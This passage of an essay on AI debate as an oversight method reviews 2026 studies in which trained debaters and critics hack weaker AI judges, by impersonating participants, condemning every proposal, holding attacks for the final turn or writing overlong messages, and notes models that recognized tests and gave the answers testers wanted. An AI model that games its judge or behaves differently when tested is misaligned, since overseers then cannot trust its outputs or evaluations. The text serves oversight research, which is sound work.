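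A debater trained against a check could similarly learn what the check rewards without becoming less willing to mislead. It might then argue well in an audit that resembles training and badly elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested for this tendency and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. An overseer could adapt their method by teaching one copy of a debater that the check applies and another that it doesn't, then comparing how often each pads its speeches.

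### An opponent during training

Early experiments trained debaters to defend assigned answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did this with questions about stories. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead asked whether a critic could keep a model from hacking its judge while the model learned to solve problems.

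The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read the model's solution with no critic. In debate, the model that wrote the solution also played the critic. A further run rewarded correct answers directly, to show roughly how much the model could learn. In the baseline and debate runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, not to set rewards.

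Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% in debate and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The comparison covers three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with rewards for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

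Debate and the baseline differed more after the peak. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance, to measure how well the verdicts matched the truth. The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer in debate. An overseer without the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability probably matters more than the two extra points.

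The baseline model learned to impersonate another participant in the exchange, and about 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An overseer could watch for this shrinkage without knowing any answers, but assessments also got shorter in the debates with a weakened judge.

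Persuasion also transferred to new problems more easily than mathematics did. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the model rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

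Debate worked only with limits on the length of the critic's messages. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless something restricts the players.

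One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against them. Critics trained with either prompt learned the same behaviour, and by late in training they rarely conceded. An overseer who writes a standard of good persuasion into the prompt but rewards only winning should expect debaters to follow the reward rather than the prompt.

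Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable. After training, they use only the generator's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as the generator learns to give better answers. By that reasoning, the judge's change of mind need not be legitimate in any individual debate. This position is reasonable for someone training a model, but it doesn't help an overseer who reads a debate to decide whether to install a particular patch.

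### Better answers from worse verdicts

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that solutions can improve while the judge gets worse. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticize solutions to mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate beat consultancy but did not match training on correct answers.

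But the judge increasingly rejected correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language, and in the longer version of the debate it often saved its attack for the last turn. A stronger judge failed in the same way, but more slowly.

A critic can make the judge less accurate while the proposer still gains by being right. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 50% of incorrect ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 40% and 10%. If 80% of proposals are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 50%, but a correct proposal is still 30 percentage points more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one.

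Wells and colleagues present one random seed per protocol, and they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the model Wells and colleagues used had nearly mastered these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues' own model could still improve at both solving and criticizing, and they limited the length of the critic's output. These differences may explain why the judge held up for one team but not the other, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

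### How fast a judge gives way

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with eight judges and no critic. He set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The table shows results for the smaller model, which initially solved 33% of the test problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
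|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Even with the best judge, the model learned to get more wrong answers accepted and did not become more accurate. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't reliably improve this model, though it prevented the collapse that happened with the weakest judges. It improved the larger model by 5.4 percentage points.

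Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong ones by the end of it (rank correlation −0.69). It is less clear what determines how fast hacking happens. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model in training, which suggests that the speed depends on the gap between them. But in two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its model was hacked sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge are too few to settle the question, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one, so they provide little evidence about overseeing a much stronger system.

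In one case, the best judge accepted a clear, orderly solution whose last line wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Checking the sum with a calculator would have exposed the error, but a check for manipulation would have passed the solution because it contained no flattery, jargon or pressure.

### Better judges

Wang's results suggest that a better judge limits the damage. Wells and colleagues think developers may want to use their most capable models as judges, because newer models seem no less aligned than older ones. But better judges still make exploitable errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, reports that the weakest model changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, while stronger models changed 12–15%.

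The overseer can also retrain the judge on examples of whatever has fooled it. The debater then trains against the new judge, which starts a race between them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model under strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists that make them consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding. Such checklists have made court decisions more consistent, but Liu and colleagues have not tested them in AI debate. A judge who uses a checklist can also be consistently wrong about an item on it.

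### Diverse juries

In his 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes having juries judge debates. He argues that debaters can steer towards a single judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If the members share a bias, voting can amplify it.

The arithmetic comes from jury theorems, which show that groups outperform individuals only in suitable circumstances (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If each juror is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But if a debater finds a subject on which each juror is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%, so the overseer would do better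 with one juror.

AI jurors often make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, going from one copy of a small model to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member jury from its five best judges, and the best jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. It explains the problem with a formula for the variance of the jury's average error,

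ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of jurors, ε is each one's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, three jurors reduce the variance by 13% compared with one, and no number of jurors can reduce it by more than 20%. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, voting weighted by confidence raised human groups' accuracy from 46% to 65%, but AI groups did not improve significantly.

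These experiments used debaters and answers that nobody had trained against the jury. Training would probably reduce the benefit, even if the jurors were independent. In the opening example, suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of bad speeches, and a speech fails if at least two flag it. Together, the checks miss 2.8% of bad speeches. If the missed speeches are as persuasive as before, they outnumber the sound ones after eight rounds of training instead of five.

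### Restricting what debaters can do

Software can enforce some restrictions, such as word limits and exact quotation, almost without error, so a debater can't learn to get overlong speeches past it. But the debater can still look for weaknesses to exploit within the rules. Kenton and colleagues' critic used more emphatic language under the 150-word limit. Word limits may also leave honest critics without room to explain a subtle error.

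Wells and colleagues propose two changes to the rules. Both sides could submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither can hold back an attack until the other can't answer. The critic could also receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that the objection is spurious, although someone must then judge whether the proposer has done so. They don't know whether such changes can together make the protocol robust or whether each one will only expose a subtler failure.

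Adding a turn for the generator to reply to the critic can also help. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words, and the critic's false claims then easily swayed it. When the generator could reply, accuracy returned nearly to the level of debates with the normal judge and no reply, even though the replies became accusatory and emphatic.

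Other restrictions failed, including asking the judge to choose between two solutions, which led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making the generator write in short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and steepened the decline that followed. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than no critic. This conflicts with Gould and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic was nearly as good as an optimized one, but they selected the best of 20 solutions, which puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run.

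### Who checks the checker?

An overseer who can't read every debate may use an AI model to judge whether each one meets the criterion. The model's verdict, for example that a speech contains no padding, is then testimony, and the overseer needs a reason to believe it. If a second model approves the verdict, the overseer needs a reason to believe that model too.

A checker, like the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested, is useful only if it is better at the task than the overseer and the overseer verifies its reports. Both conditions are hard to meet together because a better checker is harder to verify. Kenton and colleagues' model could learn to classify solutions well when they trained it with the correct answers, but it still had trouble convincing the judge, which may have been too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent.

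The regress can stop at something the overseer doesn't have to take on trust, such as a program that reruns a test, a question with a known answer or a claim small enough for a person to check. Wells and colleagues suggest training a judge on such small claims until it does at least as well as people. Relying on the judge for harder claims assumes that its skill carries over to them. The overseer can also have people recheck a random sample of the checker's verdicts, as long as the sample includes verdicts on speeches from the debater's latest stage of training.

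People then become the final checkers, so their mistakes matter too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the things debate needs to work. Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, distinguishes random errors, which a protocol can average out by asking more often, from systematic ones. If people occasionally misjudge a speech through inattention, a second opinion helps. But if they all mistake technical padding for expertise, a checker trained on their judgments will do the same. People will then agree with its verdicts on padded speeches, and the overseer will record an error rate close to zero.
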